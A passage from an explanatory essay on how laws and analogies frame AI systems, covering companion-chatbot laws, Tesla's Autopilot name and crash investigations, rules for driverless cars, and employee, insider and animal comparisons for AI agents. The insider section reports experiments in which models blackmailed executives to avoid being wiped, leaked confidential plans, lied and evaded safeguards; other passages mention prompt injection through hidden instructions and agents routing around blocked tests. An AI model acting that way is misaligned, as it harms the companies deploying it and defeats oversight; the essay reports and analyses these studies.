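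New York's law on "AI companions", also from 2025, is narrower. It covers only systems designed to simulate a continuing relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters.

There is a good case for defining things this narrowly, since a legislator who wants to stop chatbots from acting as therapists doesn't need a theory of intelligence. Williams and Winters (2025) make a similar argument in *Specific Terms for Specific Risks*, written for two American consumer and privacy groups. They point out that nobody applies the same rules to children's bicycles and commercial aircraft just because both are vehicles. They think calling everything "AI" makes each bill sound like a vote on technological progress, which helps companies that don't want rules.

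California's definition also works fairly well for the student who starts with homework. The law exempts systems used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, so a general chatbot should not be exempt just because most of its users want help with spreadsheets. New York's law depends on what a system was designed for, which may leave more room for argument.

Both definitions leave out systems that act without providing companionship. The agent in Lyon that rejected 75 job applicants had no relationship with them and may not have communicated with them before rejecting them. An agent that starts when an email arrives may have no user to remind. If a companion chatbot gained the ability to spend its user's money, California's law would still require the reminder every three hours, but its rules on suicide and disclosure would not cover the purchases.

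A chatbot law written to address companionship can't fairly be blamed for failing to regulate purchases, but legislators who have passed one may think they have dealt with the product even though it has changed. Staufer and colleagues observe that ChatGPT Agent uses a single interface for everything from answering questions to acting on websites, and that users may not realize which requests will have consequences outside the chat. A separate rule could apply to any system that can spend money, send messages or change records without approval. It would then cover a chatbot as soon as its developer added one of those abilities.

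## Autopilot and driver: self-driving cars under older names

Car regulators have already had to write rules for machines that took over a person's actions one by one, and they started with two older words. Tesla called a driver-assistance system "Autopilot", after the device in aircraft. American safety standards assumed that the "driver" would always be a person in the front seat. Both words caused problems on public roads, where officials investigate crashes, so there is more evidence of their effects than of the effects of most words for AI.

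### What pilots do while the autopilot flies

An aircraft autopilot compares instrument readings with a setting, such as an altitude, a heading or a programmed route, and moves the controls to correct any difference. Some can also land the aircraft at a suitably equipped airport. The pilots still talk to air traffic control and decide whether to turn back for a sick passenger.

Airlines train pilots for this division of work. Pilots learn how the autopilot behaves on the type of aircraft they fly, practise its failures in a simulator and go back for regular checks. At cruising altitude they often have minutes to work out what is wrong, because air traffic controllers keep other aircraft well away. Even so, when ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic in 2009 and the autopilot disconnected, the crew stalled an aircraft that could still fly, killing all 228 people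 on board.

Few drivers know much about cockpits, and they are more likely to know the expression "on autopilot", which means doing something without thinking about it. The word "autopilot" can therefore suggest either a machine that holds a course while a trained pilot watches or one that leaves nobody with anything to do.

Tesla's Autopilot combined cruise control, which adjusted the car's speed to the traffic ahead, with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), a report by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, classes it as driver assistance that needs constant human supervision. Defenders of the name can fairly say that an aircraft autopilot needs supervision too, but a Tesla owner could switch the system on without a pilot's training and might have only a few seconds to notice a stopped lorry.

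### What drivers thought the name meant

In 2018, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, tested the name in a nationally representative telephone survey of 2,005 drivers, which Teoh (2020) describes in *What's in a name?*. Interviewers asked each driver about two of five systems, chosen at random, so about 800 drivers answered questions about each name. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), drivers heard only the system's name, without the maker or any description, and then said whether activities such as texting or reading a book would be safe while using it.

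InsideEVs' *IIHS: Consumers Can Overestimate Driver-Assist Like Tesla's Autopilot* reports that 48% of survey respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, compared with 33% for Nissan's ProPilot Assist and 27% for Cadillac's Super Cruise. Six percent thought a nap would be fine with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems. Autopilot had the highest percentage for every behaviour in the survey, and the other four names differed less from one another.

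Of the five systems, only Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel in the right conditions, because it used a camera to check where they were looking. The name "Autopilot" inspired the most confidence in hands-free driving, even though that system's manual called its steering a "hands-on feature".

Tesla told Digital Trends that the survey was "not representative of the perceptions of Tesla owners". That is a reasonable objection, since few of the drivers surveyed had used such a system, and owners also see the manual and the on-screen warnings. Autopilot was also already famous in 2018, so some people were probably remembering news stories or Elon Musk's remarks, and the 15-point gap may reflect the product's reputation as well as the word itself. The gap is wider than in most of the experiments on crime metaphors, but unlike these drivers, the readers in those experiments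 had a page of facts to go on.

### What investigators found in the crashes

NHTSA began investigating after Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles at the scenes of earlier crashes. By August 2023 its investigators had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use.

| What the investigators concluded | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
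| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver switched off the steering, apparently by accident, while cruise control stayed on | 111 | 0 |
| The car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Autopilot was not fully engaged, or the crash was unrelated to it | 81 | 7 |
| The evidence was unclear | 131 | 4 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

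In 109 of the frontal crashes, the investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, including 19 in which it would have been visible for more than ten. A car at 70 mph covers about 156 metres in five seconds, which is normally enough distance to stop. The investigators could also tell what the driver did in 135 incidents. In 82% of these, the driver braked less than a second before impact or never braked.

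These drivers had satisfied Tesla's checks on whether they were paying attention. NHTSA compared the system with those of other makers and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks with a system that drivers could use very freely. Autosteer also resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering, and switched off if they persisted. The other systems the agency tested paused and then resumed, which made it easier for drivers to stay involved. In December 2023, Tesla accepted in a recall filing covering every model with Autopilot that its controls might be insufficient.

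In its one paragraph on the name, NHTSA wrote that "Autopilot" suggests drivers are not in control and "may lead" them to trust the system too much, while other makers prefer words such as "assist" and "team". "May" is appropriate because a crash log records when a driver braked but not why they were looking at their phone. Drivers may also stop watching because the car has steered well for an hour, whatever its maker calls the system. The name seems even less relevant to the crashes in which drivers accidentally switched off the steering.

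The name and the design probably each made the other more dangerous. A driver who thinks the car can manage alone will look away from the road more, and weak attention checks won't stop them. Strict checks would catch most of these drivers even if the name were misleading. A modest name would do less to make up for weak checks, since a sizeable minority of drivers thought hands-free driving was safe even with modest names.

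*Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Fatal Crash Into Fire Truck* describes a case in which a family's lawyers blamed a death on the driver's belief that his car "would drive itself". Giovanni Mendoza Martinez died when his Model S hit a parked fire engine at 70 mph, about 12 minutes after he turned on Autopilot. Tesla answered that he had ignored the manual, repeated warnings from the car and a row of flashing lights. The judge let the case go forward, but the two sides settled, so no jury decided what he had believed or whether Tesla was responsible for that belief.

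The 956 crashes also do not show whether Autopilot was more dangerous than ordinary driving, because that comparison requires a crash rate. Tesla mostly received automatic reports only of crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags go off in about 18% of the crashes that American police record. The investigators therefore relied on what happened in each crash, which was enough to find a defect.

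### California's case against the name

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had to show only that the name "Autopilot" was misleading, not that it had caused a crash. Auto Dealer Today's *California DMV Accuses Tesla of Exaggerating Hands-free Driving Software Capabilities* (2022) reported the accusations in August 2022, although the DMV's own releases date them to November 2023. The department objected to "Autopilot", to "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a line on Tesla's website about trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

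After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative judge found against Tesla over the name "Autopilot". The judge wrote that the name belonged to a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026), and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. The California DMV accepted the findings in December 2025, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), but decided to suspend only the dealer licence, and only if Tesla failed to act on the name within 60 days.

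Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving", and California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed in February that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. Tesla also discontinued Autopilot itself in the United States and Canada, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Complied With California Regulators Then Sued Them Anyway* (2026). If it had instead kept the same software under a plainer name, researchers could have checked whether drivers became more careful.

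Four days before that confirmation, Tesla had sued to overturn the finding and get the names back. It argued that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that the car was not autonomous, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026). It also complained that the DMV had called no consumers as witnesses and relied almost entirely on one law professor, according to KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026).

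The second complaint has some force, though the IIHS survey gives some idea of what consumers might have told the judge. The first is harder to assess. Warnings surely correct some people's expectations, but the survey tested the name without warnings, and the crash investigation could not separate the effect of the name from that of the warnings.

Private buyers have found it difficult to sue as a group over similar claims. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that in October 2026 a federal appeals court broke up a class action over Tesla's self-driving claims, because there was no proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement on Tesla's website. The drivers have asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. A product's name might be easier to sue over than a statement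 on a website, because buyers can hardly avoid seeing the name.

### When the driver is a computer

The word "driver" caused a different problem because it was in the rules themselves. American vehicle standards define a driver as "the occupant of a motor vehicle seated immediately behind the steering control system". In November 2015 Google asked regulators how it could certify a car with no steering wheel or pedals. It suggested that they could ignore rules that mention a driver, treat the software as the driver, or treat the left front seat as the driver's position whoever sat in it. Google did not want to add a brake pedal just to satisfy the rules, because a passenger might use it to override the software at the wrong moment.

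NHTSA (2016) replied that the software was the driver. It reasoned that if no occupant could drive the car, it made more sense to identify "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". According to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future* (2016), Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx called the reply significant but added that makers still had to prove their cars met federal standards.

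Treating the software as the driver solved less than Google had hoped. One standard required the driver to work the brakes "by means of a foot control", so a car braked by software would break the rule however well it stopped. Another required warning lights to be visible to the driver. NHTSA accepted that the software was the driver here too, but had no test for whether a light was visible to a computer. The car's turn signals switched off automatically after a turn, which largely met the purpose of the rule on signals, but that rule also required a control that worked by hand. The agency concluded that it would have to rewrite such rules or grant exemptions from them.

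The rewriting continues more than ten years later. In 2022 the agency updated 13 crash-protection standards and defined a new term, "manually operated driving controls". Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the term as essential to later changes. A draft rule in the Federal Register explains that these are the controls an occupant uses to steer and otherwise operate the vehicle in real time. Several 2026 proposals rely on the term. For instance, a car without such controls has no "driver's side", so its tyre label would go on the left side, according to the National Law Review.

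In June 2026, NHTSA proposed requiring a brake pedal only in cars with manual controls. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that every car would still have to stop within the same distance, but the test would measure that distance from when the software sends the command instead of when a foot presses the pedal. In July, the agency gave Amazon's Zoox the first exemption for a commercial robotaxi, covering parts of eight standards, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026).

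These changes mostly replace the question of who the driver is with the question of whether the car has controls an occupant can use, which an inspector can answer by looking inside.

They do not say whether the software drives well. If a car travels at speed v, its driver takes t seconds to recognize a hazard and start braking, and the brakes slow it at a rate a, then the car covers

distance = vt + v²/2a

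before it stops. The federal test measures only the second part. This made sense when the first part depended on a person, because American states test people before they let them drive. When the software is the driver, a car could pass the brake test and still fail to recognize a school bus.

Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* reports that the robotaxi company Waymo recalled thousands of cars after some drove through construction zones at speed, and that its cars had repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. NHTSA now plans to define "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars and tests to measure them, which would in effect be a driving test for software.

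### A traffic offence with nobody at the wheel

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. Lawmakers have addressed this problem in different ways. Texas treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator under traffic law, even if the owner is not in the car. A 2024 California law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which is more like a report to the regulator than a fine. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the car from prosecution for how an authorized system drives, and makes a company answerable to the regulator for it.

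None of these laws needs to decide whether software can commit an offence. They name someone who can pay, report or fix the problem.

Courts have less difficulty when a person was supposed to be watching. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its software was driving. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but not the company. The outcome followed the ordinary meaning of "driver", but it left most of the criminal responsibility with someone who had less influence than the company over how the car worked.

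Police also have to know whether a person or a system is driving. A proposal from autumn 2026 would set standards for optional cyan lamps that show when the system is driving, according to Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*. Maxim Vovenko, a member of the public, warned the agency that other drivers might cut in front of a car if they knew it would always brake. As a label, the lamp could change how people behave around the car.

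### Levels instead of names

Engineers tried to remove the ambiguity in names by stating who does what. SAE International, a standards body, divides driving automation into six levels. The table follows IIHS's short version.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Drives |
| 1 | Helps with one part of driving, such as steering or speed | Does the rest and supervises |
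| 2 | Helps with several parts at once | Watches the road and stays actively engaged |
| 3 | Drives and watches the road | Stands by to take over |
| 4 | Drives, but only in certain places or conditions | Nothing within those limits |
| 5 | Drives everywhere | Nothing |

"Level 2" is much clearer than "Autopilot" to anyone who knows the scale. A regulator who reads it knows that a person is supposed to be watching, a point the survey found many drivers got wrong. Researchers have since proposed similar scales for software agents.

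The scale defines the driver's job, but it does not measure how well a car makes sure that the driver does it. All five systems in the survey were Level 2, including the one that watched the driver's eyes and the one that investigators called an outlier. "Level 4" also had a slightly different meaning in Google's exchange with the regulator, which used an older government scale on which 4 was the highest level.

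Drivers also need to be able to tell when the division of work changes, which a pilot would have learned before the first flight. IIHS showed 80 volunteers videos filmed from behind the wheel of a Mercedes and asked what the car's systems were doing. Most of those without training struggled to tell when the lane-centering had become inactive. A brief introduction to the symbols helped many people notice, but they often couldn't explain why it had happened.

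### Where software agents differ from cars

With cars, officials counted what went wrong and then changed rules that no longer fitted. They could do this partly because driving is a bounded task. A driverless car has to reach its destination without hitting anything or breaking traffic law, so a regulator can list the skills to test. Such a list would be much harder to write for the agent in Lyon that accepts "any office task".

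Cars also fail in public, where a crash leaves wreckage and often witnesses, and federal rules require manufacturers to report many crashes that involve automated systems. When an AI agent deletes the wrong records, the only evidence may be a log on a private server, and the company that finds it might prefer not to disclose it. Researchers who wanted to repeat the Autopilot investigation for agents would first need someone to report a set of incidents comparable to its 956 cases.

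Every car also has a known maker. Tesla could recall all its cars with Autopilot because it knew which ones they were. Responsibility for an AI agent, however, is often split between several companies, and nobody can recall an AI model once its weights are public.

Regulators' fix for the term "driver" might still work for agents, because an inspector could check what a system can do without a person's approval about as easily as checking whether a car has a brake pedal. But the crash reports suggest a weakness in relying on that approval. Tesla's drivers passed the car's checks and still missed hazards that were visible for five seconds or more, and an office worker who has clicked "approve" two hundred times in a morning may not be reading closely either.

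## Employee, insider and animal: analogies made for systems that act

An office worker who approves an AI agent's actions is doing part of a manager's job, so it is natural to think of the agent as a member of staff. Companies market agents as assistants and coworkers, and managers repeat the advice to treat them like interns. Security specialists compare them to insiders, people who misuse the access their employer gave them. Some lawyers and robot researchers prefer to compare them to animals, which act on their own but can't enter into contracts. Unlike "tool", these comparisons allow for a system that takes steps nobody ordered. They also imply that each agent is an individual, while it may be one of a thousand identical copies.

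### The employee and the principal-agent problem

According to Mitchell and colleagues, Aristotle thought that managers could do without subordinates, and masters without slaves, only if every instrument could do its own work on command or by anticipating what people wanted. AI agents come fairly close to being such instruments, so it seems reasonable to draw on what people know about managing subordinates.

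Economists call the difficulty of delegation the principal-agent problem. A shop owner (the principal) hires a manager (the agent) to run the shop. The manager knows more about the daily work than the owner and may want different things, so the owner pays for some checking and still loses money on decisions she would not have made. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) applies this theory and the common law of agency to AI. In one of his examples, a user tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. The user doesn't specify which platform to use, what to sell or how aggressively to market it. A human manager would have to fill the same gaps, and the law requires human agents to interpret their instructions reasonably and sometimes to ask for clarification.

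The comparison therefore raises good questions about what the agent has authority to do and when it must report back, and it suggests some answers. For example, under the common law, an agent can normally appoint a subagent only with the principal's consent or in an emergency, which would be a sensible rule for software that can start copies of itself.

The usual remedies for a bad employee carry over much less well to AI agents. A bonus works because a manager wants money, but an AI agent has no use for money. A developer could try to build in a desire for it, but Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. AI agents also often fail because they can't do the job, which a bonus wouldn't fix.

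Punishments such as dismissal, fines, prison and disgrace deter people who value their job, money, freedom and reputation. Kolt sees no reason to assume that AI agents value any of these by default. Designing them to value their freedom might give them a reason to resist being shut down.

AI agents are in some ways easier to manage than employees. They can produce detailed logs automatically, and researchers can run experiments on them that would be impossible with staff. For example, researchers can give an agent the same chance to break a rule five hundred times and count how often it does so, which no employer could do with a new accountant.

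Anthropic relies on the employee comparison in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic uses the document to train them. Its contributors include Holden Karnofsky, who argued in 2012 that advanced AI could remain a tool. *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the document ranks Claude's principals, with Anthropic first, then the businesses that build on Claude, then their users. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* says the document also likens Claude's refusals to those of an employee, or of a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters.

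Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* objects that people give senior professionals discretion because licences and the possibility of being sued by clients make them accountable. This is a sound objection to treating Claude like a senior professional, but it also suggests that if a model can't answer for its own judgment, the company that gave it discretion has to.

Under existing law, who pays for the harm a worker causes depends on the kind of worker. Employers generally pay for harm their employees negligently cause at work, but clients usually do not pay for an independent contractor's mistakes. A company that calls its AI agent a contractor therefore implies that it should not have to pay for the agent's mistakes.

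### A junior employee, copied a thousand times

"Supervise it like a junior employee" is good advice for a single AI agent. Kolt cites Aguirre and colleagues' observation that the main difference between human and machine agents is that a company can duplicate a machine agent as often as it likes. To see how duplication affects this advice, suppose an airline hires a junior clerk to handle refund requests. The clerk handles six requests an hour and can approve up to €500 without asking. A supervisor spends two minutes reading each decision. After a few weeks without serious mistakes, she switches to spot checks.

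Then a storm grounds hundreds of flights, and the airline runs 1,000 copies of an agent that works at the same speed as the clerk. Together, the copies make 6,000 decisions an hour. The airline has one supervisor, who can read 30 decisions an hour, or 0.5% of them. It would need 200 supervisors to read them all.

Spot checks don't solve this as easily as they did with the clerk. Suppose the agent pays twice whenever a ticket carries a partner airline's code, as one ticket in 100 does. The chance that n random checks include at least one of these tickets is

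1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is only 26% for 30 checks. The supervisor will probably see nothing wrong in the first hour, while about 60 customers get a double refund. A clerk with the same bad habit would make the mistake about once every 17 hours, and a supervisor who was still reading everything could catch it the first time.

The €500 limit also stops containing the total paid out. It keeps the clerk to €3,000 an hour, but the copies could together pay out €3 million an hour without any of them exceeding the limit.

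Copies of a language model also tend to fail together. If 1,000 clerks each have an independent 1% chance of misreading a new form, about ten of them will misread it. If 1,000 identical copies share a single 1% chance, usually none of them will misread it, but occasionally all of them will. The average number of errors is the same, but when the copies fail, they make about a hundred times as many errors as the clerks usually do. Real copies fall between these two cases, because their output is partly random and each copy processes different documents.

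Using identical copies also has advantages. The supervisor can correct every copy with one change to the instructions, whereas she would have to tell each of a thousand clerks. A mistake she finds in one copy is evidence about how the others will behave.

Finally, a track record means something different for an AI system than for an employee. By a common statistical rule, a worker who makes no mistakes in n decisions probably has an error rate below 3/n, so 300 good decisions suggest a rate below 1%. The clerk needs more than a week to reach 300. The copies need three minutes, but their decisions then cover only the conditions of a single day. The developer may also replace the model overnight and keep the product's name, in which case the record describes a system that is no longer doing the work.

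An airline that followed the advice would limit total payments, start with ten copies before running a thousand, and repeat its tests whenever the model changed. It might also use other AI agents to check the refunds, which Kolt calls promising but potentially perilous because the checkers can fail in the same ways. These measures resemble quality control in a factory more than managing a junior employee.

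### The insider threat

An insider is harder to stop than an outside intruder because the insider already has access. In June 2025 Anthropic compared AI models to insiders when describing its experiments on "agentic misalignment", its term for a model acting against the company that deploys it. VentureBeat reports that the researchers tested 16 leading models in simulated companies, where each model could read company email and act on its own.

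In one scenario, the company was about to wipe the model, which had confidential information it could threaten to reveal. Lawfare quotes a message that ends "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential." Across five models from five companies, the blackmail rate ranged from 79% to 96%. In another scenario, a model had a goal such as promoting American industrial competitiveness, and its company then changed direction. An apparent competitor emailed to ask for confidential plans, and the researchers tested whether the model would hand them over. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) also reports lying and evading safeguards.

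The companies and people were fictional, and the researchers had deliberately left the models few good options. The models took harmful actions "when we closed off ethical options", according to a statement quoted in FOX 29's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds*. Anthropic published its methods so other researchers could repeat the tests.

The insider comparison is useful because it draws attention to access. Organizations protect themselves from insiders by giving people only the access they need for their jobs, requiring a second signature for dangerous actions and keeping logs that staff can't edit. None of these precautions depends on knowing what the insider is thinking, so they suit AI agents well.

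Security teams also look for motives and warning signs, such as debts, a grievance or a habit of working at strange hours. An AI agent has no debts and always works at strange hours. Employers also assume that disloyal insiders are rare, which makes a figure of 96% sound like a workforce in which nearly everyone is a blackmailer. In fact it describes one model that the researchers ran many times in the same situation. The risk in real use is

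chance of harm per task = chance that such a situation arises × chance of harm when it does,

and the experiments estimate only the last term, under artificial conditions.

Suppose one office task in a million puts an agent in a similar position, and the 96% blackmail rate still applies. An agent doing a clerk's workload of 48 tasks a day would blackmail someone about once in 87 years. A thousand copies working around the clock at the same speed would do so once a week. Both assumptions could be badly wrong, but the comparison shows why a behaviour that an employer could ignore in one insider may matter a lot in a system that many companies run at once.

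### The animal

Kate Darling, a researcher on robots and ethics at MIT, made the best-known case for the animal comparison in her 2021 book *The New Breed*. She argues that robots are better compared to animals than to people, because humans have long used animals for work, war and company without expecting them to be like us. Lawyers have considered the idea too. Kolt cites Matthew Scherer's 2018 article *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, on the legal status of autonomous systems.

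The Book of Exodus holds an owner responsible for a death caused by his ox if the ox had a habit of goring and he had ignored a warning. The common law developed a similar rule for tame animals such as dogs, although many places are now stricter with dog owners. Someone who keeps a tiger is liable for the harm it does, however careful they were. A court does not need to know what the animal intended in any of these cases. This is the best feature of the comparison with AI, because the law can hold someone responsible for a creature that acts by itself without first settling whether the creature has a mind.

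The rule about warnings might work better for AI than for oxen, because a failure in one copy of an agent is a warning about every copy, while one dog's bite is little evidence about the dog next door. A developer who hears about the failure has notice of a danger to all its customers. But a customer who hasn't heard about it would be much more like an owner whose ox had never gored anyone.

The comparison with animals is weaker on who should pay for harm. Animal law mostly concerns the keeper's liability, and few people would think of suing the breeder. But an AI agent's developer determines most of its behaviour, and the keeper may be a small business that has only just started using it. Applying the comparison literally would place too little liability on the developer.

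People also know roughly what dogs and oxen can do, because each species changes slowly and has lived alongside humans for thousands of years, whereas a new AI model may have been available for only a few weeks. A stranger may be able to hijack an agent by hiding instructions in a document that it reads, a risk that oxen do not pose. Killing a dangerous ox, as Exodus orders, ends the danger from that ox, but deleting one copy of an agent leaves any other copies running.

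### Whether humanlike language shifts the blame

Some critics think comparing software to living things is a mistake. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues that a phrase such as "AI makes a decision" confuses producing an output with deciding to use it. People choose the training data, the objective and the threshold, and an institution decides what to do with the result. Brookings recommends that laws use verbs such as "detect", "score" and "rank" for systems, and keep "decide" for people and institutions. Such a law would name the contractor that runs the face-matching program, the developer that trained it and the threshold for a match, rather than say that "AI verifies identity".

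Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), writing for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, go further and argue that humanlike language is convenient for companies that want to distance themselves, legally and ethically, from the harm their systems cause. They insist that these systems are "products—not people". They object to headlines such as "AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself", which Lawfare used for its article on the insider experiments.

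The employee comparison also has a practical weakness. A supervisor can learn something by asking a clerk what went wrong, but a chatbot can produce text that reads like an explanation without having any access to the cause. When X temporarily suspended the account of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok gave inconsistent explanations to users who asked why, and Musk then wrote that it didn't actually know. An investigator should therefore trust the logs more than the chatbot's explanation.

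A 2024 case supports the worry about blame. Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, and the customer brought a claim against the airline. A British Columbia tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

It is less clear that humanlike words change whom the public blames. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 815 Americans who passed a reading test. Most read seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems, in a humanlike or a plain version. The humanlike version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the plain version said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".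 Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by their responsibility for a harm, such as a restaurant chatbot sending a customer to a closed restaurant. They also answered questions about losing control of AI, jobs, safety testing and AI's effect on society.

The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect, and can therefore provide evidence that there was none. When they analysed the two technologies together, the evidence favoured little or no effect on 12 of 13 measures, including all three on responsibility, and was inconclusive on the other.

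Another 97 people read articles that warned of catastrophe. Afterwards they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, so a single reading session can change opinions. But even these articles barely changed how much people blamed users and developers. People may have fairly fixed ideas about responsibility, or the ranking may not be sensitive enough to detect small changes. The result on blaming the AI system was inconclusive for language models alone. The humanlike and plain articles covered language models and recommendation systems, not agents in particular, and the study did not test years of repeated exposure.

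The experiment therefore weakens the claim that humanlike words quickly shift public blame. It weakens the Brookings argument about legislation much less, because a vague verb in a statute can cause problems in court even if it doesn't change anyone's opinions.

The verbs that Brookings recommends work well for a system that scores loan applications, but less well for an agent that spends six hours trying to get a program to pass its tests. Even with an accurate list of every command the agent ran, a reader would not know what to expect next. The description "It was trying to get the tests to pass" lets the reader predict that the agent will look for another route if someone blocks one. Researchers can check this prediction by blocking a route, without knowing whether the agent feels anything.

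Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, define agents this way. They point out that a robot may cross a room and do complex goal-directed work there without having humanlike beliefs about the room. Kolt cites the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who treat AI systems as "risky agents without intentions" and think that courts could still impose liability under objective standards. Describing a system's goal does not excuse anyone. For example, "The agent was trying to raise its score, and the company had left it a way onto the internet" makes the company's role clear.

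Williams and Tobin-Miyaji also say that the evidence does not support the industry's claim that language models can meaningfully act as "agents". They cite, among other evidence, a report that 95% of business AI pilots produced no return. That is a reason to doubt the industry's marketing, but an agent that loses its owner money can still break into a computer. A risk assessor who hears only that a model predicts the next word may overlook what those words are used to do.

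### What counts as an agent

People who agree that some AI systems are agents may still mean different things by the word. *Lost in Definition*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares definitions from large technology and consulting firms. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while McKinsey suggests that anyone who has asked a model for a sonnet has already used a rudimentary agent. The firms all mention autonomy but disagree on what it is, and on whether an agent needs a language model, memory, planning, learning, perception or the ability to work with others.

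Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "agent" either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect seven from computer science. Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook counts anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, which seems to include a thermostat. A 1997 definition requires an autonomous agent to pursue "its own agenda", which excludes a thermostat and perhaps most current AI agents. A 2023 paper uses "generative agents" for simulated characters who cook breakfast and go to work. Under American agency law, only a person or an organization with legal capacity can be an agent, which excludes AI agents.

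Unclear use of the word "agent" causes problems for anyone trying to buy or test a system. CSIS warns that a military office that asks for "agentic capabilities" may get a glorified chatbot, or a system with more autonomy than the office realized. A seller can call a simple script an agent to raise the price, or call a powerful agent an assistant to avoid scrutiny. CSIS also cites a survey in which 35% of organizations, across 116 countries, had begun to use agentic AI, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing what respondents thought they were using.

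CSIS wants buyers to ask where a system fits into an organization's work, what it can start without approval, who is responsible when it acts, and which human routines will change. A planning assistant might pass every technical test and still do damage because junior officers stop questioning its suggestions.

### Profiles instead of likenesses

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose describing a system by four properties, each rated from 0 to 5. Autonomy is how far it acts without outside direction. Efficacy is how much it can change its surroundings. Goal complexity runs from a single direct aim, through many subgoals that the system has to balance, to goals it generates itself. Generality is the range of tasks it can do.

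They work out efficacy from two things: the strength of a system's effects, from constrained (1) to comprehensive (3), and the kind of environment, which may be simulated (1), mediated by people (2) or physical (3). Their table amounts to

efficacy = strength + environment − 1,

with 0 for a system that only observes. Comprehensive control of a simulation therefore gets the same score, 3, as a constrained effect on the physical world. They present these scores as rough guides and expect others to adjust the weights.

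The table below gives their published scores for ChatGPT-3.5 and the scores a coding agent would get on the same scales. The agent in this example edits files and runs commands on a company's live servers without approval, and its owner steps in only when something looks wrong.

| Property | ChatGPT-3.5 | Coding agent on live servers |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 2: replies by itself, but a person starts each task and checks the output | 4: completes whole tasks alone in normal conditions |
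| Efficacy | 2: affects the world only through its readers | 3 or 4: can change or delete working systems |
| Goal complexity | 3: handles complicated requests, with limited ability to break them down | 4: plans and orders many subgoals |
| Generality | 3: works in several domains | 3: works in several domains, mostly through software |

The two systems are equally general but differ most in what they can do without a person, which the words "chatbot" and "coworker" convey only vaguely. The profile can also help in choosing precautions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think a tightly restricted system may need only periodic review, while one at level 4 for autonomy may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it.

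The coding agent's efficacy is hard to score because a live server doesn't fit any of the three environments. It isn't simulated, the agent's commands take effect without going through a person, and it isn't a tangible object that the agent moves. Since a deleted database may be impossible to recover, the physical environment's score of 4 seems closer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools a 3, reasoning that it worked mainly through people but could also act more directly.

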